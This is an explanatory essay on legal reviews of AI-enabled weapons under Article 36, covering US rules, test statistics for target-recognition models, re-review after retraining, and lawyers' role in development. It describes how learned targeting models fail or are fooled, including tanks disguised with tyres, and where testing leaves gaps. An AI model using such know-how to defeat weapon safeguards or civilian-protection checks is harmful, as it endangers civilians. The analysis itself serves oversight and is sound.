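# Charles Kels and the legal review of AI-enabled weapons

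## Who is Charles Kels, and what is a legal review of a weapon?

Charles G. Kels is an American lawyer who has worked for the federal government and served in the Air Force Reserve as a judge advocate, the US term for a uniformed military lawyer. He writes about the law of war, the rules that govern conduct in armed conflict. Lawyers outside the United States usually call it international humanitarian law (IHL). Some lawyers in this field carry out legal reviews, which formally assess whether a new weapon, or a new way of using one, is lawful. Military lawyers have reviewed bullets, shells and missiles for decades. AI-enabled weapons, in which a machine learning model performs a function that matters to the use of force, such as recognising targets, are harder to review. The model's behaviour comes from data, so a lawyer can't determine it by reading a specification.

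No text by Kels on the legal review of AI weapons has turned up, so nobody can credit him with a position on it.

The public record of his career is mostly short, undated author notes. Lawfare, a site on national security law, lists him as a major and a senior attorney for the American Medical Association. Small Wars Journal also lists him as a major, but with a civilian job at the Department of Homeland Security. Just Security and Defense One list him as a lieutenant colonel, one rank higher, and Just Security gives his civilian post as senior attorney at Homeland Security. Every note includes a statement that his views are his own. He could have worked for the American Medical Association before or after his first period at Homeland Security, and his current rank and post are unconfirmed.

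Kels's fullest known statement on the law of war is *The Perilous Position of the Laws of War* (Kels, 2012), from December 2012, which addressed a dispute over American counterterrorism. The US government held that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda wherever al-Qaeda went, so its forces could attack members of the group without trying to arrest them first. Critics answered that wartime rules apply only where there is real fighting, and that elsewhere human rights law allows killing only as a last resort. Kels thought both sides were using the law of war to widen or narrow what the government could do. Soldiers, he wrote, learn it as a code of honour. In his view, it governs how they fight and doesn't justify starting a fight, so people who object to a campaign should take their case to the politicians who ordered it.

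Kels mentions weapons only in passing. He argued that an arrest-first rule would weaken America's capacity for "highly precise drone warfare", and that targeting a particular enemy commander can be legal because the law forbids indiscriminate violence. He also described judge advocates as people who stay well inside legal limits and want "clear, bright line rules", because they have in mind an eighteen-year-old private under terrible pressure. His example was the Bush-era argument about detention, and he drew no lesson from it about equipment such as machine-learning systems.

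The other known piece, *Congress May Make It Impossible to End a War* (Defense One, 2019), is even less related to the legal review of weapons. The Senate had voted 70 to 26 to warn against a hasty withdrawal from Syria and Afghanistan. Kels objected that Congress had never authorised the Syrian mission, and that it should vote on whether to do so before obstructing a president who wanted to end it.

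### What Article 36 requires

Weapons review concerns the equipment itself, a narrower subject than that of either article. Its main treaty basis is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. During the negotiations, some states proposed an international body to judge new weapons. The idea won little support, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, a post from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre. Article 36 as adopted leaves the reviews to each state.

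The legal scholar Jevglevskaja quotes the provision in full in *International Law and Weapons Review*. It is a single sentence, and nearly every phrase affects a reviewer's work.

- "In the study, development, acquisition or adoption". The duty follows a weapon all the way into service. A state that buys a finished missile abroad has to check it, just as the state that built it did. Starting at the study stage also lets a lawyer object while engineers can still change the design.
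- "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". "Means" takes in equipment for fighting more broadly, and a "method" is a way of using it. Lawyers generally read "new" as new to the state in question, so a second-hand howitzer counts. Nor does the thing have to kill: Jevglevskaja treats a device that only injures as a weapon all the same.
- "is under an obligation to determine". The state judges its own weapon, and nothing in the sentence makes it publish the answer. The rapporteur of the drafting committee took the view that one state's finding does not bind others, as the ICRC (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross, noted on its blog.
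- "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can do more than pass or fail the weapon. A mortar might be lawful against a position in open desert and unlawful against the same position in a crowded town, and the review can record that as a limit on use.
- "any other rule of international law applicable". The standard varies with the treaties a state has joined. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, so a party to it must reject a mine that the United States, which never joined, could in principle accept.

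### The reviewer's questions

Reviewers usually start by checking whether a treaty or customary rule bans this kind of weapon outright. Chemical and biological weapons are banned, so their review ends there. But Jevglevskaja points out that most weapons in states' arsenals fall only under general rules, which are abstract.

One rule forbids weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering. The reviewer compares the injury with the military purpose it serves. A bullet that makes wounds harder to treat without putting a soldier out of action any sooner fails this test. Adding a machine learning model to an existing missile will rarely change the result, because the warhead does the same damage however the missile is guided.

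The other general rule forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon breaks it if nobody can aim it at a specific military target, or if nobody can confine its effects to one. This rule is probably the hardest to apply to AI-enabled weapons. If a model picks out vehicles for attack, whether the weapon can be aimed depends partly on how often the model mistakes an ambulance for an armoured carrier in different light, terrain and weather. Testing can provide only part of that answer.

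Once a weapon has cleared the prohibitions, US attorneys look at restrictions on its use and at the concept of employment, the plan for how forces will fight with it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They may also recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement to keep the use lawful. For an autonomous weapon, this could well be the most useful part of the review, because it can produce a finding that a commander can apply, such as "lawful against radar emitters at sea."

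None of these questions determines whether a particular attack is lawful. Schmitt (2013) used the example of a rifle in his reply to a Human Rights Watch report that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it has used it unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even when the target is an enemy army. Schmitt complained that people kept confusing the lawfulness of a weapon with the lawfulness of its use, as they had with armed Predator drones.

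The distinction matters because some rules can be applied only at the time of an attack. Proportionality, for example, forbids an attack if the civilian harm that a commander expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. A lawyer reviewing a missile at a test range can't know who will be near the target two years later. This isn't a problem with a rifle, because the soldier makes that judgement on the spot. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This makes the distinction harder to apply, because some of what the soldier would have decided on the spot now depends on software that engineers finished months earlier. Schmitt's distinction still holds as law, but the reviewer has to consider more of the conduct of an attack than with a rifle.

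### Why the United States reviews weapons anyway

The United States signed Additional Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it as treaty law. (An article in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, wrongly describes the country as a non-signatory, but the legal result is the same.) The Department of Defense nevertheless reviews its weapons, under a policy dating from 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. One practical reason is that other treaties and customary rules bind the United States on chemical weapons, unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate attack, and the department can hardly obey them without knowing what its weapons do. A review also spares it the expense of developing a weapon it could never lawfully use.

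Customary international law determines whether states outside the Protocol have a legal duty to conduct reviews. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

Those who think such a rule exists can point to countries that review weapons without being parties to the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel. Jevglevskaja reports that Israel publicly presented its approach in 2016. JUSTICE contrasts the two countries on this point, but Jevglevskaja's statement, which gives a date, looks like the better evidence. The ICRC instead argued in a 2006 guide that every state must check the weapons it acquires, because no state may use unlawful ones. JUSTICE also mentions a basis in human rights law, since the UN Human Rights Committee has linked the right to life to legal review of new weapons.

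Few states are known to conduct these reviews. In 2006 the ICRC could name nine states that had confirmed having a review mechanism. Jevglevskaja found at least twenty through interviews and official statements. When she wrote, 174 states were parties to the Protocol and 22 were not, so roughly one state in ten was demonstrably doing what Article 36 describes. Most of the parties were apparently neglecting a duty they had accepted in writing. She lists India as sceptical of the reviews in general, and China and Brazil as sceptical of their value for autonomous weapons.

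American practice is also limited evidence of a customary rule, because a country that reviews its weapons as a matter of policy does not thereby show that it believes the law requires it to, and that belief is half of the test for custom. The ICRC's logical argument is stronger, but it establishes only a duty to avoid unlawful weapons by some means, not a customary duty to follow a formal procedure at the four stages in Article 36. On this evidence the case for a customary rule looks weak, and specialists treat the question as unsettled. The ICRC's blog refers to customary counterparts of the provision "if any", and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, discusses the article's customary status before turning to how it applies to AI. The answer matters little for the United States, which already conducts reviews, but a customary rule would affect states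 outside the Protocol that do not.

### The US rules

The American obligation therefore comes from the Pentagon's own rules. The highest-level rules are two department-wide directives, 5000.01 on buying equipment and 2311.01 on compliance with the law of war. Together they require a lawyer to review weapons the department intends to acquire.

The department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. On legal review, the directive mostly repeats the general requirement, though people sometimes mistake it for a special legal test for autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's post on the tactical edge, lawyers review the intended acquisition or modification of an autonomous weapon under the ordinary regulations. The word "modification" is important for software.

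The directive adds policy requirements. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and certain autonomous systems need approval from senior officials before development starts and again before fielding. A weapon can pass its legal review and still fail to get that approval.

In 2026, people disagreed about what the directive's terms, including "autonomous weapons", meant. In July, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The definition helps decide which systems go to the senior officials, but it has less effect on legal review, because a weapon needs one whether or not anybody calls it autonomous. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, described Senate efforts to regulate and restrict the department's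 use of AI in operations, and thought the proposals left important gaps in civilian protection.

Each service within the department has its own procedure. Army Regulation 27-53, reissued in 2019, requires a legal review of all weapons and weapon systems. The National Security Law Division, part of the office of the Army's Judge Advocate General (its most senior uniformed lawyer), conducts these reviews on that officer's behalf. The Air Force gave the equivalent job to its own Judge Advocate General. Its 2011 instruction, number 51-402, expressly covered cyber capabilities as well as weapons, an early sign that the service thought code needed legal review. In 2018 the Air Force moved the subject into a broader instruction on the law of war, number 51-401. Later editions may have replaced these documents.

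### When software counts as something to review

Much military AI does not fire weapons. A decision-support system, for example, is software that informs or recommends a military decision, which a person then makes. Fire Factory, an Israeli program of this kind, calculates munition loads and proposes which aircraft should strike which targets. Such a program is plainly not a weapon in the everyday sense, so whether Article 36 requires a legal review depends on whether the program is a "means or method of warfare".

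There is a reasonable case for leaving AI that informs strike decisions out of legal review. Commanders have always relied on maps, intelligence reports and advice from staff officers, and these are not reviewed as weapons. If everything that shapes a decision counted as a means of warfare, even weather forecasts would need review. A person also still approves the strike and answers for it.

But human approval can mean very different things. An analyst who spends an hour checking a proposed target against other intelligence is using the software as one input. If the same analyst gets two hundred proposals in a shift and confirms each within seconds, the software is in practice choosing the targets. JUSTICE argues that new tools which constitute means of warfare warrant a legal evaluation, and discusses decision-support systems such as Fire Factory in that light. It would probably be sensible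 to review any program whose output routinely affects which people or buildings come under attack, but not one that schedules truck maintenance. The Army's phrase, "weapons and weapon systems", is narrower on its face than the treaty's, so a US reviewer may have to treat a decision-support program as part of a weapon system in order to review it.

Mitt Regan of Georgetown University would go further. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), he argues that the international debate has concentrated too much on whether a human is present in the last moments before an attack. He sees an AI-enabled weapon as a "sociotechnical system", meaning people, machines and institutional rules whose interactions produce the outcome. Decision-support tools take part at several stages of the targeting cycle, the steps by which a military finds, approves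 and strikes targets. His view is persuasive as a description of how strikes happen but harder to use as a guide to review, because a lawyer who can test a program against a set of images has no comparable test for a headquarters. The treaty's word "method" may be the best legal basis for applying his view in a review, since a new routine for approving targets is arguably a new way of fighting.

*Designing Lawful Military AI*, a paper from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, starts from the position that militaries must meet review duties such as Article 36 when they bring decision-support systems into targeting. It asks them to build legal requirements into the software throughout its life. On that view, a single review before fielding would not be enough. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on experience reviewing cyber weapons,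 which also change after their makers finish them, to work out when an AI tool that keeps learning should have another legal review.

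## How can a lawyer review a weapon that learns from data and keeps being updated?

A lawyer reviewing a machine learning model has no written rules to read. For an older homing missile, an engineer wrote down the conditions for locking on to a target, such as a radar signal in a certain frequency band, and a lawyer could ask what else transmits in that band. A model that recognises vehicles consists largely of millions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusted until the model labelled a large set of example images correctly. Anyone with access can inspect the weights, but nobody can reliably work out from them whether the model will mistake a muddy ambulance for an armoured carrier, so the practical way to find out is to test it on muddy ambulances.

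Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's post on reviewing military AI, write that a reviewer has to foresee a weapon's effects in its normal or expected use. They think this can be difficult, if not impossible, without an explanation of how the system gets from input to output. "Impossible" is probably too strong where good testing is available, since regulators approve drugs on trial results without always knowing how the drugs work. Without an explanation, though, the review depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Buchan adds that the lawyer need not be a technologist but has to understand how engineers trained the system and what the test results mean. The manufacturer may hold much of that data, and Goussac and Liivoja report that contracts and trade secrets can stop the military from getting it.

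### What a clean test can prove

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model picks out armoured vehicles for attack. Testers show it 300 ambulances, buses and lorries, and it doesn't mistake any of them for a target. The model could still make this mistake, because one that made it on average once in every 200 vehicles would get through 300 trials without an error about 22% of the time.

Statisticians deal with this by calculating an upper bound on the error rate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* error-free trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the result. It is roughly 3 divided by *n*. For 300 error-free trials the bound is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials. A single error in the 300 would raise the bound to about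 1.6%.

Whether a 1% error rate is tolerable depends on the mix of military and civilian vehicles where the weapon is used. On a road with two tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, the model would mark about five civilian vehicles as targets, more than the number of tanks. In a stretch of desert with 50 tanks and one bus, it would probably not mark the bus.

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent, and 300 frames of one ambulance on one afternoon are closer to a single trial. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Suppose the testers worked only in clear weather, and the model misidentifies half of all civilian vehicles in snow. If a tenth of its encounters in the war happen in snow, its overall error rate is at least 5%, and the testers could not see this from the clean score. They can run separate trials for each condition, but the number of trials needed grows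 quickly. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations, and a 1% bound for each one takes about 7,200 clean trials.

Deception is a worse problem than snow, because an enemy can look for conditions that the testers left out and then create them. In the Lieber Institute's post on the tactical edge, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a symposium in May 2025. The enemy put tyres on its tanks, and the other side's sensors stopped recognising the tanks. Testers cannot use past images to estimate the probability of a trick that nobody has invented yet.

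Even with perfect test data, the reviewer would have no numerical legal threshold to compare it with. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, and its proportionality rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm. No rule of IHL turns either phrase into a percentage, so a lawyer can't write that a 1% error rate is lawful and a 2% rate is not. The best substitute is probably to compare the weapon with the other weapons available and with soldiers doing the same job in the same conditions, which requires testing the soldiers too.

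For decision-support systems, testers also have to examine the people who use the model. In their August 2026 article *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that AI companies mostly evaluate their language models in static settings, and that the tests that determine whether a model is safe to sell don't cover military decision support. They say testing should cover the whole arrangement, including the data, the interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000, and they write that the United States credits its systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. If, hypothetically, 1% of those targets were wrong, the systems would produce ten wrong targets a day before anybody checked. Testing the model alone can't measure how many of those ten an operator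 would catch in 20 seconds.

This part of Shoker and Dorsey's argument is convincing, but their evidence on results is harder to interpret. The monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. This counts against loose claims of precision, but the total can't show how many of those deaths began with a machine's suggestion. The Pentagon reported that new tools, including an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy, and a reviewer would need the accuracy figure.

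### Is an unpredictable weapon indiscriminate by nature?

Some critics think that better tests can't solve the problem. They argue that a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict is indiscriminate by nature, and that no reviewer should pass it. The argument rests on Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target. To aim a weapon, a commander has to know roughly what it will hit, which is impossible if the model responds to its surroundings in ways that its makers can't foresee. The ICRC (2019) similarly called an AI weapon beyond human control "unlawful by its very nature" on its blog.

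Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes and stresses that machine learning systems can adapt in real time. "Adapt" can mean that a model with fixed weights reacts to new surroundings, sometimes badly, while remaining the model that the testers examined. It can also mean that the model keeps training in the field, which makes it a different model from the one tested and greatly strengthens the case for calling it indiscriminate.

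Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the critics misunderstand the law. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at lawful targets, and in Wood's view it mainly governs how people use weapons. He gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that might mistakenly strike heavy construction vehicles in the area. Wood treats this as a foreseeable limitation that may make a particular attack unlawful, but not the weapon itself. Even that attack could be legal if destroying the tanks is important enough, a more discriminating weapon isn't available, and the risk to civilians doesn't outweigh the military advantage. Wood also notes that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers the close-in guns that navies have used against incoming missiles for decades, so anyone who objects to the whole category has to account for those guns too.

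Wood is right about most of the law, but the reply only partly resolves the worry. Wood accepts that combatants may not use a weapon that is incapable of discriminate use, so the disagreement is over the factual question of whether there is any setting in which a commander can know well enough what this weapon will hit. If there is, the reviewer can approve the weapon for that setting. This looks easy in the anti-tank example because engineers who specify a radar profile can work out which civilian machines match it. With a learned model, nobody can list the matches in advance. Wood says that a system's errors will be "fairly predictable" as long as the system is reliable, but testers still have to find out whether it is.

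People are harder targets to judge than tanks, since IHL protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Wood answers that soldiers have to express surrender clearly, for instance by laying down their arms and raising their hands, and that machines can recognise such gestures. On the wounded, Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A helicopter crew can't examine a man in a trench as an infantryman can, and isn't legally required to. But the rule can also count against a commander who launches the weapon after a test report has stated that nobody tried the model on wounded men crawling away, because the commander had that information.

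A reviewer can limit where, when and against what a force may use the weapon. A limit on place reduces the number of civilians exposed to the weapon, which mattered more than the error rate in the road and desert example. A limit on time helps ensure that the commander's information is still current. An officer who has just watched a road for an hour knows much more about the next ten minutes on it than about the next day.

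Ordinary code can enforce limits on area and time. An engineer can show the lawyer the instruction that keeps the weapon within set coordinates or shuts it down after ten minutes, although jammed navigation could still carry it over the boundary. A limit on target type, such as "tanks only", is weaker because the weapon usually depends on the learned model to tell a tank from other targets.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years ago, probably the first time such weapons had killed anyone. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the area selected for attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such a weapon is predictable, but it doesn't discriminate at all within the area, so its lawful use depends almost entirely on whether the commander has checked that no civilians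 are there.

Limits of this kind remove most of the worry about predictability for weapons that attack ships, radars or tanks in places without civilians. They help much less in a town, or against fighters who wear no uniform, a situation Wood treats separately from wars between regular armies. A reviewer who can't get good test evidence for those settings should probably rule out using the weapon in them.

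### When does an update need a new review?

All the test evidence so far concerns one version of the model, but US policy also covers later versions. Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of modified weapons as well as new ones, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't exempt autonomous weapons. Under the Army's policy, as McKee and Colclough describe it, if soldiers substantially change a fielded system's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and the Army's National Security Law Division has to review the system again.

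Repainting a weapon doesn't require a new legal review, but giving an anti-tank drone a model that recognises people surely does. Retraining is harder to judge. McKee and Colclough say the Army should consider at what point retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review.

Engineers can try to fix the model's handling of the tanks disguised with tyres by adding pictures of them to the training data and training the model again. This adjusts weights that the model also uses for other images, so it can change how the model handles unrelated vehicles. The new version might recognise the tanks but also mark a lorry full of scrap tyres, which the old version had correctly ignored. The 300 clean trials were run on the old version, so they can't show with certainty how the new one will behave. Because the intended use is unchanged, an officer could easily conclude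 that no lawyer needs to look at the new version. The "anticipated effects" half of the Army's test is more useful here, because hitting more lorries is a change in effects, but somebody has to run new trials to discover it.

Rerunning the old trials takes little work if the testers kept the images, and it would catch many faults of this kind. But it becomes less informative with each update, because engineers who keep correcting failures on the same 300 images end up with a model fitted to those images. The testers therefore also need new images that the engineers haven't seen.

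A full legal review after every change would be the most cautious policy, but it would be slow, and delay can harm civilians. If an update corrects a fault that makes the model confuse buses with troop carriers, a unit waiting for approval has to stop using the weapon or keep using the faulty version. If updates came every few days, the reviews would probably become a formality.

Thresholds agreed in advance look more workable. The original legal opinion could cover retrained versions for the same targets and terrain, provided that each version passes the old trials and a fresh set with an upper bound no worse than before. Adding a target type, moving to different terrain or removing a human check would require a new review. Goussac and Liivoja favour a similar functional approach, which they credit to the legal scholar Damian Copeland, in which the reviewer focuses on what the system does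 and whether international law regulates it, and less on whether the system counts as "new". They also compare acquiring some military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing it, so a single review at purchase is a poor fit. But thresholds depend on the same tests, and a retrained model can pass them all and still fail on a trick the testers haven't thought of.

Monitoring in the field can catch some of what the tests missed. Shoker and Dorsey want safeguards throughout a system's life, including independent auditors who examine both its technical performance and how people work with it. But monitoring reveals a fault only after the system has made a mistake, possibly after a strike, and a drone that explodes on impact may leave little evidence of what it hit. Monitoring also needs staff, and Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence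 shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. They also want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, so monitoring can't replace the earlier tests. It would be most useful combined with thresholds. If errors in the field exceeded the rate assumed in the legal opinion, the approval would lapse until a lawyer had reviewed the weapon again.

### Weapons that soldiers change near the front

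The war in Ukraine has left much less time for legal review, because each side answers the other's inventions with new ones. McKee and Colclough, Army lawyers writing in a personal capacity in November 2025, expect that forces will sometimes need to update AI targeting within hours. They call the Army's centralised review process "a single point of failure" that can't keep pace.

They suggest that a unit's own legal adviser could carry out a preliminary review, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matures. In peacetime, for example, a brigade's judge advocate could draft the review while soldiers are still experimenting with the weapon, and the National Security Law Division would complete it after the Army acquires the weapon. During combat operations, lower levels would have more authority to approve weapons. The Army could also review a base system once and let lawyers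 at the theatre headquarters, which covers a whole region, check later modifications. A board within the National Security Law Division could fast-track urgent cases, with AI-enabled screening to help set priorities.

International law leaves room for legal reviews on the battlefield. Buchan writes that even commanders there can perform them, probably with their legal advisers. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded that a legal adviser's advice at the relevant level of command can replace a formal review. But Buchan doubts that people on the battlefield will always have the technical knowledge to judge AI, or be able to reach experts who do.

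The most serious difficulty with moving legal reviews into the field is getting test results. A brigade lawyer can decide quickly whether a retrained model stays within an approved use, but only with fresh results to read, and the proposals cover who signs the opinion in much more detail than who runs the tests. The best proposal seems to be reviewing the base system once and checking modifications in theatre, as long as the first review specifies the tests for each later version and the Army sends forward the people and recorded images needed to run them. If a unit retrains a model overnight and can't test it by morning, its lawyer has no evidence about the new version, and the earlier one would usually be easier to defend because its faults and limits are known.

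## What should military lawyers do while an AI weapon is being developed?

A lawyer who first sees a weapon at the end of its development can approve, restrict or reject it, but can no longer easily change its design. According to Pump Court Chambers' *The lawyer belongs at the design table not the final gate*, an essay from a group of British barristers, many of the faults in fielded weapons arose because nobody asked the legal questions early enough, even though the engineering was often superb.

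US policy guarantees that military lawyers review some autonomous weapons early. Under Directive 3000.09, certain autonomous weapons need senior approval before development starts, and the Defense Department's law of war programme handles the legal part of that approval, according to *LAWS Need Laws*, an article from the University of Maine's law school. But neither this directive nor the general rule on legal review makes lawyers write requirements for manufacturers or help plan tests, and most ideas for involving them further are still proposals.

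### Telling manufacturers what the law requires

Suppose an army wants a drone that attacks armoured vehicles, and the draft specification requires 90% accuracy in recognising them. If the test set contains 900 armoured vehicles and 100 civilian ones, a model that marks every vehicle as a target scores 90% and passes. A lawyer can notice this without knowing how to train a model. The lawyer could ask for a separate limit on how many civilian vehicles the model marks as targets, a way to call off an attack, and a recording of the camera footage, which investigators would need after a bad strike.

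This works only if somebody writes a specification before the drone is built. Sari and Evans (2026) write in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that British procurement no longer always starts with one. Traditionally, the Ministry of Defence decides what it needs and invites companies to build it, and the first Article 36 review takes place when the ministry commits money to development. But AI companies often raise private money, build a product and then look for a military buyer. Anduril, an American company that has entered the British market, says "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need".

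Article 36 puts no duty on private companies, and the British government may have no duty under it until it supports a company's work or considers buying the result. By then, fixing a legal problem could require an expensive redesign, or restrictions that leave the system with little military value. Sari and Evans expect more calls to compromise on legal requirements as these consequences become more serious.

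In its main guidance on military AI, the ministry devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law, and tells companies to get their own legal advice. Most British AI companies are small, and many employ no lawyer. Even a company that hired a specialist couldn't settle what the law requires, because the state decides how to interpret its own obligations. Sari and Evans therefore want the ministry to work out the legal requirements for each kind of use, turn them into performance requirements, and give these to companies early. They want a central team to do this because individual commands lack the means.

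Their diagnosis is convincing, but the requirements will be hard to write because, as they acknowledge, much of the law depends on circumstances. For example, attackers must give civilians "effective" advance warning where circumstances permit, but no treaty defines "effective". The ministry can probably be precise about functions, such as recording what the sensors detected, and about how companies should report errors. It can't promise that a particular error rate will be lawful everywhere, so a company that meets the requirements will still need to wait for the review.

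### Advisers inside the companies

Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. The advisers would give advice when the company wanted it but would have no powers of oversight. Legal review would run alongside development instead of starting when the company thought it had finished.

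The proposal is mainly meant to reduce delay. In a hypothetical case, a company produces a new version of its model every two weeks, but testing and review take ten weeks. By the time reviewers find a fault in the first version, the company has built five more on top of it and may have to rework them all. Wood and Hamilton point out that the law of war review, the senior approval under Directive 3000.09 and the military's own testing all draw on the same evidence. An adviser who persuaded engineers to keep proper records of training data and test conditions could therefore save time in all three. They write that the senior approval is under the most time pressure, and they cite a presidential memorandum of June 2026 as part of the push to revise that process, so its requirements may be changing.

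The Pentagon has also tried to speed up acquisition generally. Inside Government Contracts' *From DAS to WAS* (2025), a law firm's account of the reforms, describes new executives who will make decisions on cost, schedule and performance "with speed as the priority". They will set up councils that can waive technical standards not required by statute. Such a waiver could remove tests that a legal reviewer might rely on, even though the legal review is not itself a technical standard.

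Delay is a serious objection to legal review, because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that would have protected them. The best reply is that finding problems late causes much of the delay, and an early adviser would catch some of them in a draft. But an adviser can't make 3,000 test trials run any faster, and Wood and Hamilton accept that cutting bureaucracy won't remove that difficulty either.

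Letting companies choose whether to seek legal advice is probably the weakest part of the plan, because those that most need it may be the least likely to ask. Compulsory advice would reach them, but their engineers might then treat the adviser as an inspector and say less.

### Can lawyers review a weapon they helped to shape?

A lawyer who recommended a ten-minute limit on a drone's flight will be inclined to think that ten minutes is safe. One lawyer should therefore advise the company, and another, who had no part in the design, should sign the review. Wood and Hamilton's plan is compatible with this, since their advisers would support companies without adding oversight. The reviewer should also receive the adviser's recommendations in writing, to see which ones the company ignored.

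The British case shows why this separation could be difficult. The legal branch that conducts Article 36 reviews already tries to guide clients within the defence establishment before a review begins. It has no mandate to deal with industry generally, but Sari and Evans call it a "natural fit" for that job too. They also describe its capacity as stretched and ask for more resources and careful thought about how to divide the work. In such a small team, the lawyer who advises a start-up could easily be the one who later reviews its drone. Earlier advice may be worth some loss of independence, but a different lawyer should still give the final opinion.

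Lawyers also face pressure from their superiors. Writing about legal advice on the battlefield, Cohen (2025), an Army law student, says that commanders have a disproportionate influence on judge advocates' careers through officer evaluations, and that they often press their lawyers for a "yes". A reviewer at headquarters, by contrast, has some protection because he or she doesn't normally work for the commander who wants the weapon, but this doesn't protect against pressure from the top of the department.

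Recent changes have made that kind of pressure more of a concern. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, who were responsible for those services' weapons reviews. He has since ordered an overhaul of military legal offices, with changes due within six months. Ham, a blogger who is critical of the old system's defenders, quotes Hegseth as calling the offices "bloated" and "duplicative" and saying that they had drawn judge advocates away from "advising commanders in the fight". If the overhaul moves lawyers from headquarters to units, commanders may get more advice, but it could also leave fewer people for weapons reviews, which are largely done at headquarters.

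Ham reports that Richard Harding, a former Judge Advocate General of the Air Force, took the firings as a sign that the lawyers had been "in the way of what Secretary Hegseth and others want to accomplish". Joseph Votel (2026), a retired general who led US Central Command, said at a judge advocates' dinner in May that legal advice is valuable because it is independent. In June, former judge advocates wrote on Just Security that the challenges facing military lawyers were "greater than ever", and mentioned the war with Iran and the strikes on boats in the Caribbean.

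Military lawyers have opposed civilian leaders before. Kels wrote in 2012 that judge advocates objected to the Bush administration's detention policies because the administration claimed the law of war's powers without accepting its obligations. A lawyer who has watched superiors lose their posts may be slower to object. It is unclear whether this has affected any weapons review, and outsiders would have trouble finding out because, as Buchan notes, states usually keep their reviews secret.

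### Deciding what the tests must show

Once a prototype exists, a lawyer can tell the testers which situations matter legally. For the anti-armour drone, these would include ambulances, buses, and an armoured vehicle whose crew is climbing out to surrender. Engineers might leave out the surrendering crew, because the model would still detect an armoured vehicle and they would score the detection as correct.

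US policy requires testing but gives less guidance on the legal questions that tests should address. *LAWS Need Laws* finds that Directive 3000.09 addresses distinction only in a limited way, through safety features and tests meant to guard against unintended engagements. The paper suggests that an explicit requirement to consider the law on the conduct of hostilities might better expose a weapon's shortcomings. Such a requirement would also give lawyers a stronger case for having a say in the test plan.

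Few lawyers can judge the technical evidence that comes back. Buchan proposes putting technical experts on the review committee or consulting them case by case, including experts from the company if a company designed the system. But the company wants to sell its product, so the reviewer needs at least one expert who doesn't work for it.

Buchan also says the experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit it to defensive use, restrict it to stable surroundings or require direct human control throughout. If these limits aren't enough, the reviewer may reject the system. This is a good reply to the expertise objection, because a lawyer who can't follow the evidence has a reason to restrict the weapon. But "explainable" is a demanding standard for machine learning, and a large and varied set of tests can partly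 make up for a missing explanation.

In *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers* (2019), Coppersmith, an Air Force colonel and lawyer, predicted that human advisers would struggle to keep up with autonomous weapons. Coppersmith wanted Air Force lawyers to develop a legal AI that clients could build into these weapons. The lawyers would check that such AI systems had suitable training and good data, and would monitor their output. Such tools could help a reviewer search thousands of pages of test records. But if one were used to decide whether an attack is lawful, somebody would have to test its model as well as the weapon's.

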